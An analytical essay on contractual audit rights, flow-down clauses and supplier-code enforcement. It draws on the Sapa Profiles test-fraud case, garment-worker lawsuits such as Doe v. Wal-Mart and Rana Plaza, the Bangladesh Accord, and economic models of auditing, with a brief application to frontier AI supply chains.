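# Contractual Audit Rights and Supply-Chain Clauses as Private Enforcement for High-Risk Technologies

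## What a contractual audit right is and how it reaches down a supply chain

A contractual audit right lets one party to a contract inspect the other's premises, records, processes or systems, or send someone else to do so. Buyers of parts for rockets, aircraft and nuclear plants write such rights into their purchase orders. The orders usually also impose a notification duty, which requires the supplier to report a defect, an incident or a change within a set time, and give the buyer some power to refuse the goods or stop buying. In this form of private enforcement, trading partners use contractual remedies to hold a firm to its safety duties, where a regulator would use fines and licences.

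Engineers and lawyers count a supplier's distance from the final buyer in tiers. For example, Orbital Sciences Corporation built the Taurus XL rockets that launched two NASA satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory. Orbital sold to NASA and was tier one. Sapa Profiles, Inc. (SPI) sold to Orbital and was tier two. SPI made the aluminium for the rockets' frangible joints, seams that an explosive charge breaks open to release the nose cone. NASA blames SPI's metal for the loss of both missions, in 2009 and 2011, but SPI disputes this. Real chains have more branches, and NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release* names another firm, Ensign-Bickford Aerospace and Defense, as the maker of the joint assembly.

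NASA's requirement for metal of known strength reached SPI's plant in Portland through other firms' contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) with SPI's parent company describes how this worked under a 1998 NASA contract worth up to $400 million. (The agreement identifies the prime contractor only as a firm in Dulles, Virginia; NASA names Orbital as the builder that received SPI's certificates.) The prime contract and the subcontracts below it required aluminium certified to the specifications of SAE, a standards body. To certify a lot, SPI's laboratory stretched a sample until it broke and recorded the stress at which it deformed permanently, the most stress it could bear, and how far it lengthened. Someone at the plant typed the results onto a certificate, an employee signed it, and it went out with the shipment as evidence for the firms further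 up the chain. NASA does some testing of its own, but its director for launch services, Jim Norman, explained that it cannot retest every component, so it pays for suppliers to test and certify.

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to put the same duties into its contracts with its own suppliers. Buyers need it because of privity, the rule that, in general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. NASA could enforce the launch contract against Orbital, and Orbital could enforce the purchase order against SPI, but NASA was not a party to the purchase order. An outsider can enforce a contract if it counts as a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties meant the contract to benefit, and courts decide who qualifies.

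### The parts of an audit clause

Aerojet Rocketdyne's *AR1* (2024), the quality terms that bind the American rocket-engine maker's suppliers, contains most of the usual elements of a contractual audit right. BAE Systems' *NSS Supplier Quality Requirements* (2025), from the defence company's navigation and sensor business, contains several of the others.

The scope of a buyer's rights can include both observing a supplier's work and controlling parts of it. Aerojet Rocketdyne may station visiting or resident staff in a supplier's plant for any purpose, including to verify tests. The supplier must give them working space, equipment and access to every area they need for as long as work under the order continues. NASA calls this kind of right "insight" and reserves "oversight" for the power to direct or approve a contractor's work. Aerojet Rocketdyne has some oversight too, because a supplier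 must give 60 days' notice of any change of material, process, ownership or plant location and wait for approval before delivering the affected items.

Aerojet Rocketdyne extends the audit right to its customers and to government representatives, so the firm or agency at the top of the chain can inspect suppliers at the bottom. BAE Systems goes slightly further, extending the right to anyone it designates.

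BAE Systems promises its suppliers reasonable notice, while Aerojet Rocketdyne's right-of-entry clause has no notice period. Suppliers have fair reasons to want one, because a plant has a production schedule and may hold other customers' secrets. But notice can also give a supplier time to hide improper testing from an auditor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the supervisor of SPI's laboratory had technicians run the testing machines faster than the standard allowed, and had them turn the speed down before customer visits and audits.

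Extending audit rights to the lower tiers takes more drafting, because the buyer has no contract with the firms there. Aerojet Rocketdyne requires its suppliers to pass on every requirement that applies to the hardware. Where Aerojet Rocketdyne owns the design, the tier-one firm's purchase order must also state that the articles are for Aerojet Rocketdyne's use, so a tier-two machine shop knows whose part it is making. Lockheed Martin's flow-down clause includes itself among the requirements that suppliers must pass on, so each tier has to bind the next. Ultra Electronics passes access rights down in its own supplier terms, under which its suppliers agree to give Northrop Grumman, and Northrop Grumman's customer, reasonable access to the places where the work is done. These arrangements reach the lower tiers only if every firm in the chain copies the clauses into its own orders. Under AS9100,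 the aerospace industry's quality management standard, each organisation decides which flow-downs its orders need, as the certification body NSF points out, although a customer can remove that choice by contract.

The financial terms mostly favour the buyer. The supplier provides the rooms and equipment. If Aerojet Rocketdyne finds nonconforming parts in a lot at any time, it may return the whole lot at the supplier's expense. Depending on a supplier's risk and performance, BAE Systems can place a third party in the plant at the supplier's expense. A buyer that sends its own inspectors still has to pay their wages and travel, which is a reason to send them rarely.

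Confidentiality protects the audited supplier, but it can also keep findings from people who could use them. NASA withheld the full report on the Glory failure, partly because it contained information that the company considered proprietary, and released a summary. Aerospace buyers have made a partial exception for audit results. Aerojet Rocketdyne requires suppliers to open their records, including audit reports, in two industry databases, OASIS and Nadcap. It also reserves the right to enter its own major findings in OASIS, where the supplier's other customers can learn of them.

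Finding a fault achieves little unless the supplier has to fix it. After a corrective-action request from Aerojet Rocketdyne, a supplier has 48 hours for short-term containment of the affected items, and usually 30 days to report the root cause and the steps it took to prevent a recurrence. If it discovers that it has probably already shipped bad parts, it must report this immediately and add details within seven days. Some buyers also require notice of changes in the supplier's standing. Lockheed Martin allows ten days to report a lost certification or an adverse action by another customer or an agency, and BAE Systems allows 48 hours to report a revoked or suspended certificate. These notification duties let the buyer learn of problems without a visit, but they rely on the supplier to report itself, which a firm that falsifies its results will not do.

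Record keeping mattered a great deal in SPI's case. When NASA's inspector general demanded documents in 2013, SPI first produced black-and-white scans. The originals, which investigators requested in 2014, showed failing numbers altered in ink of a different colour. BAE Systems requires suppliers to keep inspection reports on the first articles they produce in their original format, for ten years plus the current one. The length of the retention period also matters. Northrop Grumman's *PT&P Quality Assurance Provisions* (2025) set a minimum of seven years after an order's last delivery. Metal that SPI shipped around March 2007 later failed NASA's tests despite a passing certificate, and nobody could recover the original test data. A seven-year retention period starting with that shipment would have ended in 2014, a year before SPI's quality staff and lawyers discovered that the laboratory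 was altering results by computer.

### Remedies, and what they cost the party that uses them

The table below lists the remedies from mildest to most severe. The last column gives the costs when the buyer enforces the remedy.

| Remedy | What the buyer does | What it costs the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective-action plan | Demands a cause and a fix by a deadline | Staff time to check the answer |
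| Withheld payment | Rejects the goods, or pays less or later | A late part, and often a quarrel about the defect |
| Suspension | Stops orders or work until the supplier complies | Idle production if there is no second source |
| Termination | Ends the contract | The search for a replacement, and its qualification tests |
| Damages | Claims its losses in court or arbitration | Legal fees, years of delay, the burden of proof |
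| Exclusion | Bars the supplier from future work | Fewer bidders and probably higher prices |

A termination clause, however firmly worded, is less of a threat to a supplier that knows it is the only qualified source of a part. The buyer can ask for corrective action every month, but it cannot easily drop that supplier.

The remedies also serve different purposes. Cafaggi's *The Regulatory Functions of Transnational Commercial Contracts* contrasts commercial remedies, which compensate the victim of a breach, with a contract's regulatory provisions, which aim to restore compliance and deter further violations. A corrective-action plan may fix the supplier's process without paying the buyer anything, whereas damages pay the buyer but may leave the process unchanged. The same act can trigger both kinds of remedy. In Cafaggi's example, a farmer who exceeds the pesticide limits in a code of conduct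 also breaches the sales contract. The farmer then faces replacement of the goods, a price cut or damages under the contract, as well as warnings, fines or exclusion under the code.

In SPI's case, the state imposed the heaviest sanctions. The company, by then renamed Hydro Extrusion Portland, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was ordered to pay $34.1 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, INC., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc* (2019). It also forfeited $1.8 million, which matches its profit on the orders with false test results. Refunds and other payments to customers totaled just over $2 million. NASA had also suspended the company, barring it from government contracting from September 2015. A private buyer has no comparable power. It can remove a supplier from its own list, as the aerospace manufacturer AEC warns it may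 do to firms that engage in certain practices without prior approval, but the supplier can still sell elsewhere.

### Certificates and audits

A certificate of conformance is the supplier's own statement that the goods meet the specification. In a second-party audit, the buyer's staff inspect the supplier themselves. In a third-party audit, an outsider does the inspection, and the audited firm usually chooses and pays that outsider. Despite the similar name, an AS9100 certificate comes from a third-party audit, since an accredited registrar issues it after examining the supplier's quality system. Customers who share a supplier can also commission a pooled audit, a single inspection on behalf of them all.

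Buyers sometimes substitute one of these forms of assurance for another. Lockheed Martin may accept registration by an accredited third party, but it requires an on-site survey of a manufacturer that only declares its own compliance with one of the aerospace standards. The supplier remains responsible in either case. BAE Systems states that its inspections do not relieve a supplier of its duty to deliver conforming goods, and that it may still reject the goods after inspecting them.

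Outside evidence is most useful to a buyer when the supplier does not control how it reaches them. In May 2002 SPI sent four samples to an independent laboratory, and all four failed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, staff at the plant changed a 5 to an 8 on one of the laboratory's forms, whited out a second result, and issued passing certificates to two contractors. The laboratory had tested correctly, but it sent its results to SPI, which altered them before reporting to customers. SPI's internal audit was also unreliable. The plant's manager told an employee to keep the visiting auditor away from a cabinet of altered forms, and the auditor, SPI's laboratory supervisor, was himself altering results by computer.

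### The chain behind a frontier AI model

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on several tiers of suppliers. Chip makers sell processors to the firms that equip data centres. Compute providers rent out those chips and data centres, often as a cloud service, for developers to train and run their models on. Data suppliers deliver training material, sometimes with a provenance warranty, a promise about where the data came from and how they obtained it. Outside testers examine the models. Customers then build the models into their own products under an acceptable-use policy, the part of the service contract that lists forbidden uses and lets the seller suspend service. Here the seller may police the buyer. A compute provider can run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who a client is, who owns it and what it will do with the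 product, but loses revenue if it cuts the client off. Duties like those in aerospace also pass along the AI supply chain. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes African firms whose EU customers may demand audit clauses, warranties, incident notices and indemnities even where it is doubtful that the EU's AI Act applies to those firms directly. It adds that a customer may not get full information from an AI vendor because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights.

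Suppliers in any of these chains may sign such clauses without changing what they do. SPI's employees falsified more than 6,000 test results between 1996 and 2015, even though contracts required certified metal and customers visited the plant. But SPI is one supplier, and a criminal case reveals only failures, so it cannot show how many other firms kept their tests honest because a buyer might inspect them. Measuring that effect requires comparing suppliers who face audits with similar suppliers who do not, or following the same plants before and after a buyer begins to enforce the clauses.

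## Who can enforce the clauses, and what courts have decided

An audit clause works only if someone with the legal power to enforce it also wants to. The buyer has that power but may care more about getting cheap goods on time. The people an unsafe supplier is most likely to hurt are usually its own workers. They have good reason to want inspections, but under the doctrine of privity they can't enforce the supply contract because they aren't parties to it. They can claim to be third-party beneficiaries of the contract, or they can sue the buyer for negligence. To succeed in negligence, they must show that the buyer owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care for them in particular.

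Garment workers have tried both routes, so most of the case law comes from clothing. (Firms in a space launch seldom test these questions against each other, because they sign cross-waivers, mutual promises not to sue for their own losses.)

### Doe v. Wal-Mart

In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code called "Standards for Suppliers" and made it part of its supply contracts. Suppliers had to follow local law and industry standards on matters such as pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. Under a paragraph headed "Right of Inspection", Wal-Mart or a third party "will undertake affirmative measures", such as visiting factories, to implement and monitor the standards. A supplier that broke the standards or refused an inspection could lose its outstanding orders and all future business.

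Employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California in 2005. They alleged that only eight percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that factories coached workers on what to tell auditors, and that Wal-Mart's inspectors were under pressure to write positive reports. They also alleged that the low prices and short deadlines Wal-Mart set for suppliers forced them to break its supplier code. Wal-Mart asked for dismissal before any evidence was heard, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true. Wal-Mart still won, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009).

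The workers' main argument was that the words "will undertake" promised the suppliers that Wal-Mart would carry out inspections, and that this promise was made for the workers' benefit. The judges held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without adopting a duty to do so. They pointed to the paragraph's heading and to the fact that a supplier could lose its orders for breaking the code, while Wal-Mart faced no penalty if it never inspected. A third-party beneficiary cannot have greater rights than the party that received the promise, and the suppliers had received no promise of inspection. Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* finds this reading sensible, though the workers' argument would have been much weaker if the contract had said "may inspect".

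The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to maintain decent conditions. The suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart, and a beneficiary can generally sue only the party that made the promise. The workers might therefore have had a claim against their own employers, but not against Wal-Mart, which set the prices. The court did not need to decide whether they had a claim against their employers.

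Their other theories also failed. The Ninth Circuit held that Wal-Mart was not a joint employer because it lacked day-to-day authority over employment decisions. The court treated deadlines, prices and quality requirements as ordinary terms between a buyer and a seller, and inspections as a way to check compliance with the contract, not to direct anyone's work. Under that reasoning, the allegation that the prices and deadlines had caused the violations did not make Wal-Mart an employer. A claim for unjust enrichment, which would have made Wal-Mart give up profits from the workers' mistreatment, failed because the connection between a buyer and its supplier's employees was too remote.

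The workers framed negligence in four ways, and each failed because Wal-Mart owed them no duty. The version closest to the audit right was "negligent undertaking". In California, someone who undertakes to protect another person must do it with care. The judges found no such undertaking, because Wal-Mart had only kept the right to cancel orders if an inspection turned up a breach. They said any inspections it did make were "gratuitous" and created no duty to protect anybody.

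The court applied California law, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. Even so, the fairly obvious safe course for a buyer's lawyer is to draft inspection as a right and disclaim any duty to inspect. In 2007, the law firm Proskauer was already advising multinationals to consider legal disclaimers in their supplier codes, although it also recommended enforcing the codes aggressively.

### The Rana Plaza lawsuits

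Rana Plaza, a building in Savar, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,130 people and injuring 2,520. Survivors and relatives sued Western retailers in Delaware and in Ontario.

The Delaware defendants were J.C. Penney, The Children's Place and Wal-Mart. According to the case digest in Midpage's *Abdur Rahaman v. J.C. Penney Corporation, Inc* (2016), the court held that Bangladeshi law set a one-year deadline for suing, and the plaintiffs had filed after more than two years. The court also found no duty of care under Delaware law, because the plaintiffs worked for independent contractors and alleged only that the retailers had failed to act. Delaware law makes exceptions, for instance when a company actively controls the work or voluntarily assumes responsibility for safety, but the court found that the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts to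 fit one. The plaintiffs also cited the retailers' ethical-sourcing statements, but these did not change the result.

Doorey (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, quotes the Delaware court's view that the retailers "could not be reasonably expected to take precautions against a building collapse" when they chose to buy from Bangladesh. This is hard to accept given the history he collects. The collapse of a sweater factory in the same town killed 65 workers in 2005, and the collapse of a five-storey building in Dhaka killed 22 people in 2006. In 2010 unions and campaigners asked buyers to press the government for an urgent review of every multi-storey building that housed garment production.

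The Ontario case, *Das v. George Weston*, had stronger facts for the plaintiffs. Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, bought clothes from Pearl Global, which subcontracted to New Wave in Rana Plaza. Loblaw knew and approved of this, its staff visited the building, and its orders made up about half of New Wave's work. Loblaw's supplier code was part of its contract with Pearl and extended to subcontractors, so it worked somewhat like a flow-down clause, although New Wave had not signed the contract.

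Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, to audit against the code. The basic audit cost $1,200, which the audited factory paid. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would have checked the building's construction and structural integrity, but Loblaw chose the basic version. The auditors found 21 breaches in 2011 and nine more in 2012, including a missing factory licence. In their 2011 report, they noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of illegally built floors jutting out over the original structure. Neither company followed up on the breaches.

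Justice Perell dismissed the case in 2017, before trial. Like the Delaware court, he applied Bangladesh's one-year limit, which barred every claim except those of plaintiffs who had been minors when the building fell. He held that those claims would fail too, because Loblaw had no control over the factory and the workers had not relied on its code, since they would not have known about it. He accepted that there were policy reasons for liability, such as preventing Canadian companies from exploiting weak regulation abroad, but he feared that companies would learn from a ruling against Loblaw that safety standards "attract claims". He also ordered the plaintiffs to pay about C$2.3 million towards the defendants' legal costs, which Doorey reports may be the largest award of its kind in Canada for a case dismissed without a trial.

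Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal. The appeal judges' reasoning on audits is narrower than Justice Perell's and probably more important for anyone drafting a clause. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party to perform*, they acknowledged that a retailer or its auditor could owe duties to third parties, possibly including these workers, but they limited any duty to what each company had undertaken to do. Neither had undertaken to check the structure, so neither had a duty to find out that it was unsound.

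### Why inspecting more can mean owing more

This reasoning gives a buyer an awkward incentive. If its duty can extend only as far as its audits, each hazard it adds to the checklist is another hazard that a court might hold it responsible for missing. Had Loblaw ordered the fuller audit, it could no longer have argued that structural safety was outside the job. It might also have learned that the building was unsafe, and a buyer that knows this and keeps ordering is in a worse position in court than one that never looked. (There is no sign that Loblaw reasoned this way. Six days after the collapse its staff met Bureau Veritas to discuss the expanded audits.)

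The decided cases give buyers little reason to worry. No court in these cases held a retailer liable for inspecting, and the Ninth Circuit held that Wal-Mart's voluntary inspections created no duty. But Doorey describes a different kind of case that suggests some risk. Canada's Supreme Court found a sufficiently close relationship between replacement miners and Pinkerton's, a security company guarding their mine during a bitter labour dispute. Pinkerton's had assured the miners that it would take reasonable precautions, and they had relied on that. A retailer that told factory workers which hazards it had checked would resemble Pinkerton's more than Loblaw did. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the retailer to limit both its inspections and what it tells workers about them.

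Justice Perell thought that liability would discourage companies from adopting codes. Doorey replies that the ruling rewards codes adopted for show, because Loblaw got credit for a programme whose findings it had ignored. Both may be right, since liability could reduce the number of codes but make companies take the remaining ones more seriously. The judgments contain no evidence on which effect is larger. Courts could give buyers more reason to act on the audits they already pay for by holding them liable for breaches they found and ignored.

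### A certified factory burns

An audit also failed to protect workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi where a fire killed more than 250 people on 11 September 2012. The factory reportedly had a single exit and barred windows, according to DW's *German court rejects Pakistani KiK lawsuit*. The Clean Clothes Campaign notes that the Italian auditing company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, three weeks before the fire.

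The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing retailer that took around 75 percent of its production capacity, according to LexBlog. Four Pakistanis sued KiK in Dortmund for €30,000 each plus any lost earnings. According to BHR Law's *Kik Case*, they relied on KiK's economic power over the factory and on KiK's right to claim a breach of the code of conduct the two firms had agreed. This was a better test of the control argument than either Rana Plaza suit, because few suppliers can ignore a customer that takes three quarters of their output. KiK could point to a Pakistani investigation that blamed arson, but the claimants' lawyer argued that poor fire safety had raised the number of deaths, whoever started the fire.

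The German court did not reach these arguments because in January 2019 it dismissed the claims as filed too late under Pakistani law. It had accepted jurisdiction in 2016. According to the court's press release, *Landgericht Dortmund weist Klage gegen KIK wegen Verjährung ab* (2019), the judges left open whether such claims exist in Pakistani law. They therefore did not rule on the code of conduct either, which Dispute Resolution Germany calls somewhat unfortunate. Before the claimants filed, KiK had agreed to waive the time limit, according to a statement from the claimants' side, ECCHR, AEFFAA, NTUF & Medico International's *German Court dismisses Pakistani's complaint against KiK* (2019).

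In September 2018, survivors and campaigners filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should have found child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and should have demanded repairs before issuing the certificate. The office can mediate and make recommendations, but it is not a court and cannot order anyone to pay. RINA did not sign the mediation agreement, and in December 2020 the office recommended that it make a "humanitarian gesture" to the families, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* (2020). The Clean Clothes Campaign complained that RINA had refused even to show it the audit reports. RINA (2021) answered that it was committed to carrying out the proposed measures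 "as far as possible".

### Clauses that bind the buyer too

A working group of the American Bar Association has drafted model contract clauses that share responsibility between buyer and supplier. Wal-Mart's contracts put all of it on the supplier, which promised decent conditions and could lose its orders if it broke that promise. Wal-Mart did not promise to inspect. Sharing responsibility gives the buyer duties too. In principle, these can extend to its prices and deadlines, which the plaintiffs in *Doe* blamed for the violations.

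This is a fair reply to the worry about liability, because a buyer that has promised to look for hazards breaks the contract by not looking. But the buyer makes that promise to the supplier, and a supplier that depends on the buyer's next order is unlikely to sue it over low prices. Workers can sue only if the contract gives them that right. The clauses are also voluntary, and a large retailer has little commercial reason to accept duties that its competitors refuse.

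### The Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza collapse led to an agreement that groups outside the supply contract could enforce. In May 2013 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and a group of labour organisations issued the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Loblaw signed it the same month. The brands made their promises directly to the unions, so the unions did not have to argue that they were third-party beneficiaries.

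Doorey describes an enforceable system of safety monitoring and reporting that covered the structural integrity of factory buildings, which Loblaw's basic audit had left out. The inspection reports were public, so workers could learn what inspectors had found in their building.

A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could take it to arbitration. The union could rely on duties the brand had accepted in writing, whereas the plaintiffs in Delaware and Ontario first had to persuade a judge that a retailer owed them any duty.

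The Accord still bound only the brands that chose to sign it. The first agreement ran until May 2018, and the parties then renewed it. The field experiment in Bangladeshi factories, discussed below, is better evidence of whether this kind of enforcement makes factories safer than the text of an agreement is.

### What outsiders need from a clause

For outsiders to be able to enforce a clause, the buyer must promise to inspect, which Wal-Mart did not do. The promise must set a date and name the hazards, and the contract must specify the consequences if the buyer fails to inspect. The contract must also name the workers, or a union acting for them, as entitled to enforce that promise against the buyer. If only the supplier makes a promise, the workers would probably have a claim only against their own employer.

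Procedure needs as much care, since time limits ended most of the Rana Plaza claims and all of those against KiK. The parties can choose the governing law and an arbitral tribunal in advance, and agree on a realistic deadline for claims where that law allows it. They should publish the inspection reports, because workers cannot enforce a duty to repair a crack they don't know about. Someone also has to be able to pay for the case, and a union federation can bear the risk of a costs order like the one in *Das* more easily than an injured machinist can.

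Buyers seldom accept terms like these voluntarily. Doorey recounts that the clothing company PVH and the retailer Tchibo signed an earlier version of the Accord, which was open for signature in 2012 but needed four more major buyers to take effect. A factory fire killed 112 workers that November, but the four additional buyers still had not signed when Rana Plaza collapsed.

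## What economic theory says about when buyers police suppliers

A supplier deciding whether to cut corners weighs a certain saving against an uncertain punishment. Suppose a plant can save s in a year by skipping a test. Its buyer audits it that year with probability p, an audit detects the skipped test with probability d, and detection costs the plant L in refunds, rework and profit on lost orders. If the plant cares only about money, it complies when p × d × L is at least s.

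Suppose a plant would save $2 million a year by cheating, would lose $20 million if caught, and has a 50% chance of getting past an audit. If p is the chance of an audit in a given year, the expected penalty is p × 0.5 × $20 million, so the plant complies if p is at least 0.2, or about one audit every five years. If auditors caught every fault, one audit every ten years would be enough. If they caught one in ten, they would have to come every year, and below that even yearly audits would not be enough. SPI's laboratory slowed its testing machines before customers arrived, which in effect kept the chance of detection close to zero.

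The punishment also has to be much larger than the gain, because a buyer that only recovered the $2 million would have to catch the plant every time. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, since some suppliers are more honest than this model assumes and some faults come to light without an audit when the part breaks. But because the three terms multiply, a buyer that neglects one can't easily make up for it with the other two.

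### Suppliers that the buyer cannot replace

Most of L usually comes from lost future orders. Suppose these make up $17 million of the $20 million. If the plant is the only qualified source of a part, it knows the buyer will keep ordering no matter what the auditors find, so L falls to $3 million. The plant would then comply only if p were at least 1.33, which is impossible for a probability, so it will cut corners even if the buyer audits it every year.

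Dropping a supplier is also costly for buyers that do have alternatives. *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks* (Zhang, Aydin and Parker, 2019) models a buyer that, when a supplier fails an audit, must either rectify the problem or drop the supplier, along with any others that depend on it. The paper shows that dropping a supplier reduces competition in the network, so the buyer then pays more for its inputs. A buyer that foresees this has some reason to audit less thoroughly.

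A buyer's leverage also depends on the supplier's alternatives. Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, expect private rules to work best where a large buyer has many small suppliers with few other customers. They cite Richard Locke's research on clothing, which found that a single global brand accounts for only a small fraction of most suppliers' business. A factory that sells a twentieth of its output to one brand loses little if that brand leaves.

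Several small customers can make L larger by acting together. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, by Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, analyses two ways of doing this. Two buyers can split the cost of a single audit, or they can audit separately and exchange reports. In either case both buyers punish a supplier that fails, and the model shows advantages over separate audits with separate penalties. The plant above illustrates one likely reason. If two customers each account for half of its $20 million loss and act alone, each has to audit with probability 0.2. If the plant loses both customers when either one finds a failure, a probability of about 0.1 each is enough. The aerospace databases in which buyers see each other's findings could have a similar effect if the other buyers act on what they read.

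### Clauses that get lost on the way down

If each tier independently passes on a flow-down clause with probability 0.8, the chance that the clause gets past four tiers is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In most such chains, the firm at the bottom has therefore not agreed to the clause. For the clause to get past four tiers 80 percent of the time, each tier would have to pass it on about 95 percent of the time.

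Evidence from the 2000s suggests that even 0.8 may be too high. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh 2007) found little indication that many of the environmental requirements large firms place on suppliers reach beyond tier one. Ford, for example, required its tier-one suppliers to meet its environmental standard but only encouraged them to ask the same of tier two.

Independent certifiers offer a way around this. Cafaggi points out that a certifier can check a supplier's dealings with the tiers below it, so the buyer no longer relies entirely on its direct supplier to police them. In one contract he cites, the seller and producers of bananas for Chiquita had to keep their farms certified under SA8000, the working-conditions standard. A farm that lost its certificate had six months to regain it before Chiquita could suspend purchases from that farm. However, the supplier signs the contract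 with the certifier, even though the certifier is supposed to work for the buyer. A certificate also still depends on d, as the fire at the newly certified factory in Karachi showed.

### What the buyer gains from an audit

A buyer gains from auditing only if the expected savings exceed the cost. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of catching a supplier that is cheating, and finding the fault in time saves the buyer $1 million. If the buyer thinks the supplier is cheating with probability q, an audit is worth q × 0.5 × $1 million to it, which exceeds the cost only if q is above 0.1. A buyer that thinks cheating is less likely than this will stop auditing. Suppliers that notice will start to cheat, and auditing will become worthwhile again.

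Game theorists would expect the two sides to settle where neither gains by changing course. Here, that means the buyer audits 20% of the time and the plant cheats 10% of the time. A harsher penalty lets the buyer audit less often, but in this version of the model it does not reduce cheating unless the buyer collects the penalty. The buyer can do better by committing in advance to a fixed rate of audits, whatever it believes about its suppliers. The Ninth Circuit read Wal-Mart's contracts as containing no such commitment.

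The gap between private and public interest widens when a fault mostly hurts people other than the buyer. Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm, $9 million of it to workers or neighbours. An audit is worth its cost to society once q exceeds 0.01, but the buyer still waits until q exceeds 0.1. Between those two values, the buyer skips audits that would prevent more expected harm than they cost.

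When weak metal destroys a rocket, the customer loses its satellite, but when a clothing factory collapses, the retailer can usually buy its shirts elsewhere. Publicity can make the buyer bear some of the harm, so Mayer and Gereffi expect private rules to be strongest in firms with famous brands. They contrast Nike and Starbucks with ADM and Cargill, grain traders that have enormous leverage over their suppliers but almost no consumer brand recognition. Cafaggi likewise argues that reputational sanctions hurt the buyer more than the supplier that broke the rule, because the buyer is closer to the consumer. Few consumers could name the maker of a rocket's separation joint, so in aerospace the buyer's incentive has to come from its own losses or from its customers.

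### When more auditing backfires

The plant can also spend money to fool the auditor. Suppose it spends $500,000 a year coaching staff and keeping a second set of records, which cuts d from 0.5 to 0.05. At the audit rate that was enough before, 0.2, cheating and hiding it would cost the plant about $700,000 a year in effort and expected punishment, while compliance would cost $2 million. Even with an audit every year, cheating and hiding it would cost only $1.5 million. To make the plant comply, the buyer would need about three audits every two years, more than seven times the old rate.

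*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* sets out a "backfiring condition" under which a buyer that audits more, publishes negative audit reports or lends the supplier money causes the supplier to put more effort into hiding information and less into preventing harm. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the condition holds in real factories. But it does mean that a rising pass rate isn't proof of safer plants.

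Even an honest audit report gives only a snapshot of a supplier's practices, so Kraft, Valdés and Zheng, in *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*, treat an audit as a signal of the supplier's true practices. A buyer can make it harder for a supplier to hide problems by arriving unannounced, talking to workers away from the site, or collecting raw test data straight from the machine. In the example above, if these steps brought d back up to 0.5, the buyer would again need only one audit every five years.

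### The case for governing by contract

Vandenbergh defends private contracts as a way to regulate where governments can't or won't. An importing country has little power over a foreign factory, and the factory's own government may lack inspectors or be captured by industry. Treaties are slow to negotiate and hard to enforce. World trade law can also treat rules about how a product was made, rather than what it contains, as barriers to trade.

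A purchase contract avoids these obstacles. Customers, investors, employees and campaigners put pressure on a retailer, which may also worry about lawsuits and future regulation. The retailer responds by adding requirements to its supply contracts, which it can enforce by suing or by buying elsewhere. More than half of the large firms in Vandenbergh's sample placed environmental requirements on their suppliers.

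Some of the motives he describes are commercial. Wal-Mart was already seeking a reliable long-term supply of wild fish when it decided to require sustainability certificates. A big buyer may also gain when suppliers invest in cleaner equipment and raise their prices to every customer, because its competitors then pay part of the cost. Once one large firm yields to pressure, others may need less persuading. Home Depot adopted rules on timber after hundreds of protests, and its rival Lowe's reportedly did so after two phone calls.

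Vandenbergh compares the results with the alternatives and doesn't claim that they are good in absolute terms. For many environmental harms abroad, the alternatives he mainly sees are lax national and international regulation, or markets in which buyers make no environmental demands. He therefore recommends contracts to fill gaps and doubts that they can replace government in many cases.

Cafaggi focuses more on the contracts themselves. He argues that they have become a means of regulation, and that lawyers should study the whole supply chain instead of each sale within it. A contract can make an international guideline binding on a firm that had no legal duty to follow it. It can also make firms cooperate after a breach, which a claim for damages between two parties would not do. If one company breaks a food-safety clause, companies further along the chain may have to find and remove the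 hazard, even if they have no contract with the company at fault. Cafaggi also recognizes that a buyer with enough market power can impose these rules on firms that have not freely agreed to them.

Both arguments apply somewhat differently to dangerous technologies. Vandenbergh's comparison with lax regulation suits a forest in a country with few inspectors better than an aluminium plant in Oregon, where the state could prosecute. In places like Oregon, contracts have to add something to what regulators already do, such as more frequent visits or a faster response. Cafaggi's point about cooperation carries over more easily, because a bad lot of metal, like a bad lot of food, can reach several manufacturers before anyone notices.

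### The critics' case

Another objection is that buyers are unelected and so not accountable to the people their standards affect. Vandenbergh makes much of this argument himself. Retailers write their own standards with little or no input from those people, who may even disagree with the aims, for instance if they would accept more pollution in return for jobs. The public can't easily check on the firms, because contracts are usually secret. A company can announce a strict standard and then soften it in the contract, by applying it only where "commercially feasible" or turning a requirement into a preference.

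Enforcement is also selective. Mayer and Gereffi argue that pressure depends on how easily campaigners can mobilise people, which is only loosely related to how serious the problem is. Consumers rallied to protect dolphins from tuna nets, and retailers adopted "dolphin safe" rules, but less appealing fish got much less protection. This is a serious weakness for hazardous technology, because a small chance of a very large accident gives campaigners no photographs to show until the accident happens.

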